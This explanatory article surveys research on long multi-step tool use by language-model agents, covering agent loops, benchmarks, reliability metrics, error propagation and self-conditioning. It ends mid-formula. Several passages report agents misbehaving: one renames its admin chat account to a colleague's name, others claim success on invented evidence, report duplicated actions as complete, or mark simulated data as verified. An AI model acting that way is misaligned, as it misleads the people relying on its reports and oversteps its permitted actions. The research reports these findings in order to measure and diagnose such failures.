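# Extensive Multi-Step Tool Use as a Distinct Capability in Large Language Models

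## What is a tool call, and what is a long run of them?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. By itself it cannot look up today's weather, change a database or send an email. Tool calling lets it do these things through other software. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

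Some tasks need only one tool call, while others need hundreds, with the right next step depending on what earlier calls returned or changed. Extensive multi-step tool use means pursuing a goal through tens to thousands of such dependent calls. Whether this is a distinct capability or ordinary tool calling repeated many times is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "distinct" means.

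### One call from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the weather in Paris. A developer has already described a weather function to the model. In OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, the example description consists of a name (`get_weather`), a line on what the function does, and its parameters, which are a location and units (either Celsius or Fahrenheit). This description is text in the model's context, alongside the instructions and the user's question, so every function a developer adds takes up room. OpenAI suggests, as a soft rule, making fewer than 20 functions available at the start.

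Given all this text, the model writes either an ordinary answer or a call. For the Paris question, it calls `get_weather` with the argument "Paris". Writing the call doesn't execute it, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness is the software around the model that executes its calls, returns results, manages its context and determines when the run ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness.

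The harness takes the name and arguments, queries a weather service and gets back, say, 25 degrees. It adds this result to the context. Each call has an identifier, which is used to match the result to the call later, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The harness then sends the model the function description and the question again, along with the call and the result. The model uses this longer text to write the sentence that the user sees. The harness has to resend the earlier text because the model keeps no memory between the two requests, so the text it receives is its only record of having made a call.

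An exchange like this is fairly easy to grade by checking whether the model called a function when it should have, chose the right one and filled in the right arguments. *T1-Bench* (2026), a standard test for agents, compares function names, arguments and outputs with a reference answer. This kind of work is called single-turn tool calling. The model answers one request with one call or one batch of calls, and makes no later decision that depends on the results.

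### From one call to a run

A run begins when the model, with a result in its context, writes another call instead of an answer. Anthropic describes the mechanism as a loop. The harness sends the model a request. If the response ends in a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result and sends the longer context back. It repeats this until the model stops for another reason, such as giving a final answer or reaching a length limit. The loop takes little code. Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* starts with a single tool call and has programmers write the loop by hand soon after. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs on the same kind of loop, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

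To see what the loop adds, suppose a user asks an agent to sort out the March invoice from a supplier called Marlow.

| Step | Call | Result | Where the content of the call comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search invoices for Marlow, March | Invoice 881, €4,180, for order 5520 | The user's request |
| 2 | Fetch order 5520 | Order total €3,800 | The order number in step 1 |
| 3 | Email Marlow about the €380 difference | Message sent | The two amounts in steps 1 and 2 |
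| 4 | Wait, then check for a reply | Marlow confirms €3,800 | The email sent in step 3 |
| 5 | Change invoice 881 to €3,800 | Record saved | The reply in step 4 |
| 6 | Fetch invoice 881 again | Amount shows €3,800 | The change made in step 5 |

None of these calls is much harder to write than the weather lookup, though step 4 may involve waiting a day for a reply. But the user's request supplies the content of only the first call. If the agent fetched the wrong order in step 2, step 3 would produce a well-written email about a discrepancy that does not exist, and a grader who saw only step 3 might find no fault with it. The email would also have already been sent, because steps 3 and 5, unlike a weather lookup, change things outside the conversation.

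Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, write the process down compactly. At step $t$ the model chooses an action

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $h_t$ is the history (the original request and every action, result and observation since), and $m_t$ stands for any notes or summaries that the agent keeps. The action is either a tool call or a final answer. Executing function $d$ with arguments $u$, when the world is in state $s$, yields two things:

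$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

The model receives the feedback $f$ but may not see all of the new state $s'$. For example, it can't tell from "message sent" whether anyone at Marlow has read the message. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of calls and their results, ending with the final answer.

In this notation, the weather lookup is a trajectory with one call, and the same rule governs every step of a longer run. This gives some support to the view that long runs are nothing special. But the notation describes the task, so it doesn't settle whether a model chooses as well at step 900, when $h_t$ is long and messy, as at step 1.

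### Parallel calls, sequences, conversations and long runs

Xu and colleagues note that writers in this field use its terms loosely. Four arrangements in particular are often confused with one another: several tool calls in parallel, several tool calls in sequence, several messages from a user, and a long autonomous run.

The software company Cohere distinguishes single-step from multi-step tool use. In Cohere's *Single-step vs Multi-step*, a user asks whether either of two pizza restaurants has a table at 9 p.m. The model can query both at once because neither query needs the other's answer, so Cohere counts this as a single step. Another user asks, "What was the weather where I was yesterday?" The model has to call a location tool, learn that the user was in Toronto, and then call the weather tool. According to Cohere's *Multi-step Tool Use (Agents)*, a model in single-step mode cannot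 use the result of one call in a later one. Cohere's comparison of the two modes gives a maximum of one step for single-step mode and 15 for multi-step mode. Cohere's "step" can include several calls, but from here on, a step means one call together with its result.

The number of calls is thus a poor guide to the kind of task. A request for the temperature in 200 cities produces 200 calls, but a mistake in one affects only that city's result. The invoice task takes six calls, and a mistake in the second can spoil the remaining four.

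"Multi-turn" often refers to the user's turns in a conversation, though some papers use "turn" for a call and its result, which is a step. *MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts tool use by whether a dialogue has one turn or several and one tool or several. Its dialogues average 2.6 turns and 5.6 tools, so even "multi-turn, multi-tool" use can be short. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) mixes user messages and tool calls more thoroughly. In one of its tasks, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop's rules allow only the return or only the exchanges, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent may ask questions, look things up and quote prices, but the correct outcome includes only one change to the database, the return of the bottle.

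In a long autonomous run, the user typically sends one message, and the loop then continues for tens to thousands of steps. The run may include parallel batches, and the user may occasionally step in, but it is distinguished by a long chain of steps that depend on earlier ones and by how little correction comes from outside. A customer in a conversation can object on hearing the wrong order number, whereas an agent in an autonomous run has to notice the error itself.

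### How the practice developed

Early research dealt with short exchanges. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a Google model with worked examples that alternate a written thought, an action and an observation. They capped runs at seven steps on a question-answering test and five on a fact-checking test because more steps did not help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced ReAct's gains to the similarity between the examples and the test problems, rather than to the alternation of thought and action. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to use tools. The model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, a filter kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and the model then learned from the filtered text. Toolformer made at most one call per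 input. It also could not feed one tool's output into another, because the procedure generated each tool's calls independently and the training text therefore contained no chains. Commercial function calling arrived in June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to write the arguments in JSON, a standard data format. By 2026, Xu and colleagues described the field's central problem as having moved from making isolated calls to coordinating many tools over long trajectories.

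### Training, context and thinking

Models acquire their abilities in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web, books and code. Mid-training continues this prediction on selected or synthetic data. Developers then adapt the model to its final use by fine-tuning it on worked examples and training it to give answers that people prefer. Van Duijn and colleagues place tool-use training in the fine-tuning step. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well the attempts score.

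A model in use has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, so an early error in a long run can harm later steps. Errors don't carry forward this way in pre-training, because the model is given the correct word after each guess.

The context window is the amount of text that a model can consider at once. Function descriptions, messages, calls and results all count toward it. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a task with many calls can fill the window quickly, after which the model may lose track of its original goal. Harnesses therefore summarize or drop older material, which risks losing something that a later step needs.

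Thinking is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and developers usually strengthen it with reinforcement learning. It has no effect on the outside world, but it becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next action, so the harness should preserve it. OpenAI, for example, tells developers who use its reasoning models to send the reasoning back with the tool results.

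### Measuring repeated attempts

Models do not behave identically each time, so evaluators often run the same task more than once. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, pass@k the share solved in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k the share solved in all k. The last two can differ greatly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds one time in four. In ten attempts, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding every time.

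To estimate these measures for one task, evaluators make $n$ attempts (at least $k$), count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average over tasks. The first formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Putting the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ into $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$ instead gives results that are consistently too low. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. They argued that pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt, whereas a customer service agent has to get it right every time. *T1-Bench* includes both metrics.

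Averaging across tasks can mislead. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on all three measures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all of eight. If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of solving every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. It must have solved some tasks reliably and others closer to half the time.

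### Four senses of "distinct"

All of these measures grade whole runs, and a low score alone does not show that long tool use is a different ability from making single calls. The claim that it is a different ability can mean at least four things, and each requires its own evidence.

- Long runs may make extra demands. Settling the invoice requires the agent to keep track of which emails it has sent and to check that a change took effect, and nothing in the weather lookup exercises either skill.
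- They may fail more often than single-call error rates predict. A model that gets each of the six invoice steps right 95% of the time, independently, should finish about 74% of such tasks. If it finishes only half, errors on single calls do not account for the shortfall.
- They may rank models differently. If the model that writes the best single calls is regularly not the one that completes the most long runs, the two kinds of test are measuring different things.
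- They may need their own training, in the sense that practice on single calls does little for long runs. Toolformer, which saw no chains in training and could not chain, looks like an early example. It is a weak one, because its designers also capped it at one call per input.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, long runs could require skills that single calls don't, but the same general improvements in models might supply both sets of skills. Models would then rank the same on both tasks, and long runs would need no separate training.

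## What does a long run demand that a single call does not?

A single call maps a request to an action. A grader can check that action against a reference answer and ignore whatever happens next.

A run takes more describing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a sequence in which each action leads to an observation and a new state:

$$\tau = (x_0, a_0, o_1, x_1, a_1, o_2, x_2, \ldots, x_T)$$

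Here $x_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, $a_t$ is an action, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes as a result. The task is also more than a request. It has four parts:

$$S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$$

$G$ is a test that the final state must pass, $I$ a set of conditions that must hold along the way, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of permitted actions and $B$ a budget. A run completes its task if $G(x_T)$ holds. It complies with the rules only if, in addition, every action belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ and the conditions in $I$ hold wherever they apply. In the invoice task, an agent that changed the amount to €3,800 without writing to Marlow would leave the right figure in the database, but it would break a rule if the company requires the supplier's confirmation.

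Evaluators apply these criteria in different ways. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test built on simulated office, shopping and chat software, compares the final state with the starting state and a target. An agent passes only if it has made every required change and no others. That method would miss a double charge that the agent later refunded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore counts each time an action takes effect, even if the agent later reverses it. Xu and colleagues treat the budget as a trade-off rather than a fixed limit, and subtract a weighted cost from the reward for finishing the task.

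Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon if its result depends on whether the agent can keep track of state, respect dependencies or recover from problems across interactions. They set no minimum number of steps. By this definition, the six-call invoice task qualifies, but looking up the temperature in 200 cities does not. The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor measure because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. By that count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars takes eight actions.

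### The agent that renamed itself

Wang and colleagues examine a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's account in the chat and changed the name on that account to "Alex Turner". It then wrote a question addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 steps it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

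Nearly all of these calls were well formed. The administration page accepted the new name, the chat delivered the message, and waiting is sensible after asking a question. A test of format alone would have passed nearly all of the run. A stricter test that compared each call with a reference answer would have failed the rename, which was outside $\mathcal{A}$, and the message, which went to the wrong person. These were also the only two calls that changed anything outside the agent.

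Neither test accounts for the 81 steps of waiting. The agent waited because it believed Alex had received the question. Two observations in the log showed otherwise, but the agent never went back to check. The rename may have been just a bad decision, one that a model might also make in a single-call test that supplied the same history. That is a fair explanation of how the trouble started, but not of why the agent let it continue for most of the run.

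### Keeping track of state and order

An agent learns about its environment only from what its calls return, so it has to keep track of the current state itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because there was no repository there. Changing folders is a very simple call, and the difficulty lay in checking which folder the agent had ended up in.

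Many calls also depend on earlier ones. In *ComplexMCP*, a call is valid only if the current state contains something a preceding call produced. To send a chat message, an agent may first have to turn on network acceleration, look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and obtain the necessary privilege. The benchmark therefore separates malformed calls from well-formed calls that fail because of the environment's state, such as a query about a user who doesn't exist. Li, Yang and colleagues found that agents often failed to check whether the environment was ready.

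Sometimes the software accepts a call that comes too early. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. The deletion would have been harmless a few steps later.

### Noticing evidence, changing the plan and recovering

In another run from Zhao and colleagues, Google's Gemini had to create a shared directory at a given location. Its first command produced the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the machine lacks sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it did not have permission. Its next command was to create the directory and, if that succeeded, run sudo. This produced the same message, so the directory must have existed by then. Still assuming it lacked permission, the agent switched to a temporary folder and then to its home folder,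 where it set up the directory with the correct access rules but in the wrong location.

In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix a problem it had misdiagnosed. These runs account for 39% of all steps taken after the point where annotators judged a run lost.

Visible signs of error appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before they were lost. Part of this gap may come from how the runs were compared. The median failed run was lost one step after its decisive error, which left little time to respond, and harder tasks may produce signs that are harder to interpret.

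An agent can make mistakes during a long run and still succeed if it recovers from them. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. An agent can also give up too soon. In *ComplexMCP*, GPT-5.1 often responded to an error by politely abandoning the task instead of looking for another way to complete it.

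### Effects that outlast the mistake

An agent can safely repeat a weather lookup but not an order. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs containing several calls. A program might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and place an order. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, and an agent that rewrites and reruns the program may repeat them.

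The researchers sampled 200 possible cases of a program stopping halfway from recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. They replayed each case and compared the database before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. These comparisons confirmed that a program had stopped halfway in 145 cases, and the researchers could determine the outcome in 143 of them. The agent's recovery did harm in 30. Weighted to represent the full set of cases, the rate of harm was 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. In others, the agent emptied a cart that had existed before the run, ordered the wrong product, or saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street. In all 30 cases, the harm remained at the end of the run.

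These figures come mostly from one shopping application, and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, produced more than half of the confirmed cases. A more general finding is that a rule that looked for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because it misses a wrong order placed for the first time. To catch such an order, a monitor has to compare the state with the task.

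Li built a sandbox of six services in which a request can time out even though it has gone through, so a retry can duplicate the action. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once usually checked what had happened before retrying, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. The same frontier models did much worse when an immediate lookup could not settle the question. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice. Avoiding duplicates therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the services it uses. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

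Undoing an effect can be harder than avoiding it, since the agent usually doesn't own the system it changed. It can apologize for a mistaken email but can't unsend it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered provided any way to roll back.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent in a long run has to decide after every result whether to continue, while a single call ends by itself. In the invoice task, waiting a day for Marlow's reply is correct. The renamed agent also waited for a reply, but the person it was waiting for had never received the question.

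In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the step after which the agent never successfully corrected itself. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that step. In the rest, agents repaired the wrong problem, repeated an approach that had already failed, ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, or claimed success on invented evidence. Such fabrication occurred in 26% of all failed runs, and its median starting point was the marked step.

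We shouldn't expect an agent to recognize that step as easily as an annotator who has read the whole run. The researchers tested this by giving another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of each run and asking whether the run was already lost. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, but even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of the lost runs.

### Where errors enter

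In their main study, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles share a task. Most of the runs come from a public collection called Who&When. For each run, the annotator identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and recorded how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

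In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as passing the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool as if it were a real key. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Agents typically made a new plan that kept the old belief. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

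The selection of runs weakens these results. The study included only failed runs, and a response that removed the error would usually have led to a success, so it is not surprising that no response worked. Without successful runs for comparison, the study also cannot show whether agents overlook more evidence when they fail than when they succeed. Many of the runs were short. The larger group had a median of nine steps, and in a run of that length, 0.18 of the way through is the second step. The systems were older, and some of their faults could not occur in a single agent. In ten runs, for instance, the fault was in how the agents shared the work, typically because a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task.

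The model Claude did all the annotation, and no human checked a subset of it. But the Who&When collection has human labels for the decisive mistake in each run. Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 of 88 runs and later in 11.

Coding agents provide a better test of whether errors enter early. Zhao and colleagues analyzed 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, each in three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and its first visible sign appeared around step 16.

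Both studies rely on someone reading a finished run and picking out the step where it went wrong, which is difficult. Trained annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed only moderately on which steps were errors (a kappa of 0.538, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An automatic method in *TrajAudit* (2026) found the right step in 19% to 26% of runs when the error came in the first fifth of the run, and in 54% to 57% when it came near the middle. When the method was wrong, it picked a step that was too late 81% of the time. If annotators share this bias, errors occur even earlier than they are labeled.

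Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to do without such judgments. They took failed runs by two open models on software repair tasks, restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps, and measured how often it went on to succeed. The quantity they estimated is

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t, \text{ remaining budget})$$

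A step counted as damaging if $V$ fell when the agent took it. The largest fall came a median of 28% of the way through the run for one model and 27% for the other, so the finding that damage starts early does not depend on anyone's reading of the record. For the first model, the largest fall usually came before the agent had edited any code, often when it adopted a wrong diagnosis.

The same experiment casts doubt on the finer detail in studies that use models as annotators. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the chance of success did not fall, and the two newest of these models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but half of the human labels that the researchers tested were also on steps where the chance of success did not fall. The question may be part of the problem,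 because many runs did not go wrong at any one step. In 30 of the first model's 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

Early errors complicate the claim that long runs make extra demands. By step 7 an agent has little history to lose track of, so the length of the run is unlikely to explain the mistake. Length matters afterwards, when the agent has many chances to find the error or build on it. However, Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures make up a growing share of failures as tasks get longer. A model labelled these failures, though it agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. Their finding is compatible with early errors, since an agent may adopt a wrong plan at step 7 and forget at step 70 the requirement that would have exposed it.

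## Is a long run only many single calls multiplied together?

The simplest account of a long run treats it as many single calls in a row. It assumes that every step has the same chance of being right, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Under these assumptions, a run of 900 steps needs no ability that a single call doesn't, and it fails more often only because it has more chances to fail. The earlier estimate that a model with 95% accuracy should finish about 74% of invoice tasks came from this account.

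### The arithmetic

Let $p$ be the step accuracy, which is the share of steps that a model carries out correctly. The chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

To find how long a run can get before the chance of success drops to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms. This gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, and therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The horizon length, $H_s$, is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate $s$, usually 50%. At 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. If the required success rate is 90%, the horizon of the 99% model is only about 10 steps.

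When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same small gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon much more for a good model than for a poor one. Raising $p$ from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step, while raising it from 98% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 34 steps to 69.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in a March 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token carries some risk of an error that the model cannot correct, the chance that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially with its length.

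*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the more hopeful conclusion that a test of single steps can show progress slowing down even as the feasible length of a run keeps doubling. A model has to raise its step accuracy from 50% to 71% to double its horizon from 1 step to 2, but only from 97.9% to 98.9% to double it from 32 steps to 64. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that the horizon for software tasks was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, ever smaller gains in step accuracy are enough to sustain that pace.

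The formula alone doesn't settle the disagreement. LeCun's conclusion holds only if errors stay too frequent and the model cannot undo them. The hopeful conclusion depends on step accuracy continuing to improve and not falling as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls during a run.

### Adding numbers for a hundred steps

They designed a task that requires neither a plan nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. The user sends one word at a time, and the model replies with the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Looking up a word stands in for calling a tool, and adding its value stands in for using the result. The paper calls each exchange a turn, which is one step when the exchange contains one word.

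The researchers graded each step on whether the model added the right amount to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early error therefore makes the final answer wrong but does not count against later steps, so a fall in step accuracy means the model has become worse at the step itself.

Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. This implies an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%, so accuracy on the first step was a poor predictor of accuracy on later ones. Larger models completed more steps before making a mistake, even among those that were nearly perfect on the first step.

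The hard part for the models was keeping track of a running total, especially alongside another operation. They stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up words or only added numbers. When the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its own running total, accuracy slowly declined. It declined faster when the model also had to look the number up. A test of single operations would miss this difficulty.

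### Self-conditioning

Step accuracy could fall as a task goes on because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100.

With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, which suggests that the longer context itself reduced their accuracy. Greater size largely fixed this problem, and the largest models tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

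A likely explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the most probable way, and a conversation full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models had thinking turned on. They were as accurate at step 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the pattern. The setup also deleted the thinking from earlier steps, which may have led the models to approach each step afresh. In the thinking the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

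Other remedies were less successful:

- Ordinary written reasoning, from models without special training for it, did not prevent self-conditioning.
- Telling models to recheck the total at every step helped the Gemma models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made new errors while rechecking.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers brought only a small improvement.
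- Showing the model only the most recent exchanges worked well. It suits this task because the new total depends only on the last total and the new word.

The result for thinking models may not fully apply to tool use. In the running-sum task, all the words remain in the conversation, so a model can ignore its old answers and add everything up again. An agent using tools may have to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong supplier. If deleting old thinking did help, that is also in some tension with the usual advice to preserve it between tool calls.

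Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published failures from three agent tests. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These cases only loosely resemble self-conditioning, because they include an agent repeating an earlier mistake or misjudging its progress. The agent that renamed itself would probably count, although its false belief explains the long wait just as well.

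The models in these experiments date from 2025. In a further test, the researchers sent many words at once and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond six. Those scores are now old, and the test involved no tool calls. The planted-error experiment remains more useful because it shows that step accuracy can depend on what happened earlier, which the formula $p^n$ rules out.

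### Longer problems are often harder

Changing only the length of a real tool-use task is difficult. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned worked solutions to mathematics problems into about 12,000 small Python tools and 7,700 questions. For each question, they estimated how many tool uses the solution requires, counting only those that depend on one another. Accuracy fell as this number rose, even when the model had the right tools.

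A problem with a six-step solution is usually harder than one with a two-step solution, with or without tools. Harder problems may have a lower success rate per call ($p$) as well as more calls ($n$). A graph of accuracy against length can't separate these two effects, so a drop that looks like errors multiplying may partly come from a lower $p$.

Another difficulty with counting the calls a model actually makes, as Choi and colleagues also do, is that the model chooses how many to make. A struggling model may make more calls, which would make the length of the run partly a result of failure. Comparing answers given with and without a tool call can mislead for the same reason. With only the right tools available, Claude 4.6 answered 97.9% of questions correctly when it called a tool and 99.5% when it didn't. The tools may not have lowered its accuracy, since a model has more reason to call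 one when a question is hard.

The test is also no longer a good measure of tool use for recent models. GPT-5 scored 99.2% while calling a tool on only 3.9% of questions.

### How strict scoring creates a gap

The scoring rule can make results on long tasks look worse even if the model is equally accurate throughout. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted seven benchmarks into one format and scored them two ways. Flexible scoring gives credit for the share of calls that are right, while strict scoring gives a whole conversation zero if any call is wrong.

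If a model gets each call right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its flexible score on conversations with ten calls would be 90% and its strict score 35%. With 80% accuracy and twenty calls, the scores would be 80% and about 1%. A model that gets 80% of its calls right can therefore have a strict score near zero on long conversations.

Strict scoring can also penalize harmless calls. One UniToolCall measure gives credit only if the model makes exactly as many calls as the reference answer does. A model that made an extra lookup to confirm an order number would score zero, and longer conversations give it more chances to make extra lookups.

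In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. A build succeeds only if it passes all its test plans, which average 32 per product. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds, which Catasta describes as a reliability gap. If both figures belong to the same model, however, its builds succeed more often than the roughly 52% (0.98^32) that independent errors would predict. The most likely reason is that failures cluster in a few builds.

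The arithmetic also helps explain how quickly these scores can rise. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent plans per product, an increase in the success rate on each plan from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that rise.

All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable for someone who needs the whole product to work. But a high partial score alongside a low all-or-nothing score is evidence of a separate ability only if the all-or-nothing score is lower than the success rates of the single calls, multiplied together, would predict.

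### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to the time a task takes. In *Is there a half life for the success rates of AI agents* (2025), Ord used METR's data on how often agents complete research-engineering tasks and how long the same tasks take a human. A constant risk of failure for each minute of human work explained the results well. An agent's success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

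$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, or risk of failure per minute, and $T$ is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Ord took the good fit as a sign that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the task.

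Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The correction comes from a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds one parameter, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^\kappa}$$

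If $\kappa$ is 1, the risk per minute is constant. If it is below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost to use, Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ are about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, with no relation to a model's size. The formula gives these success rates:

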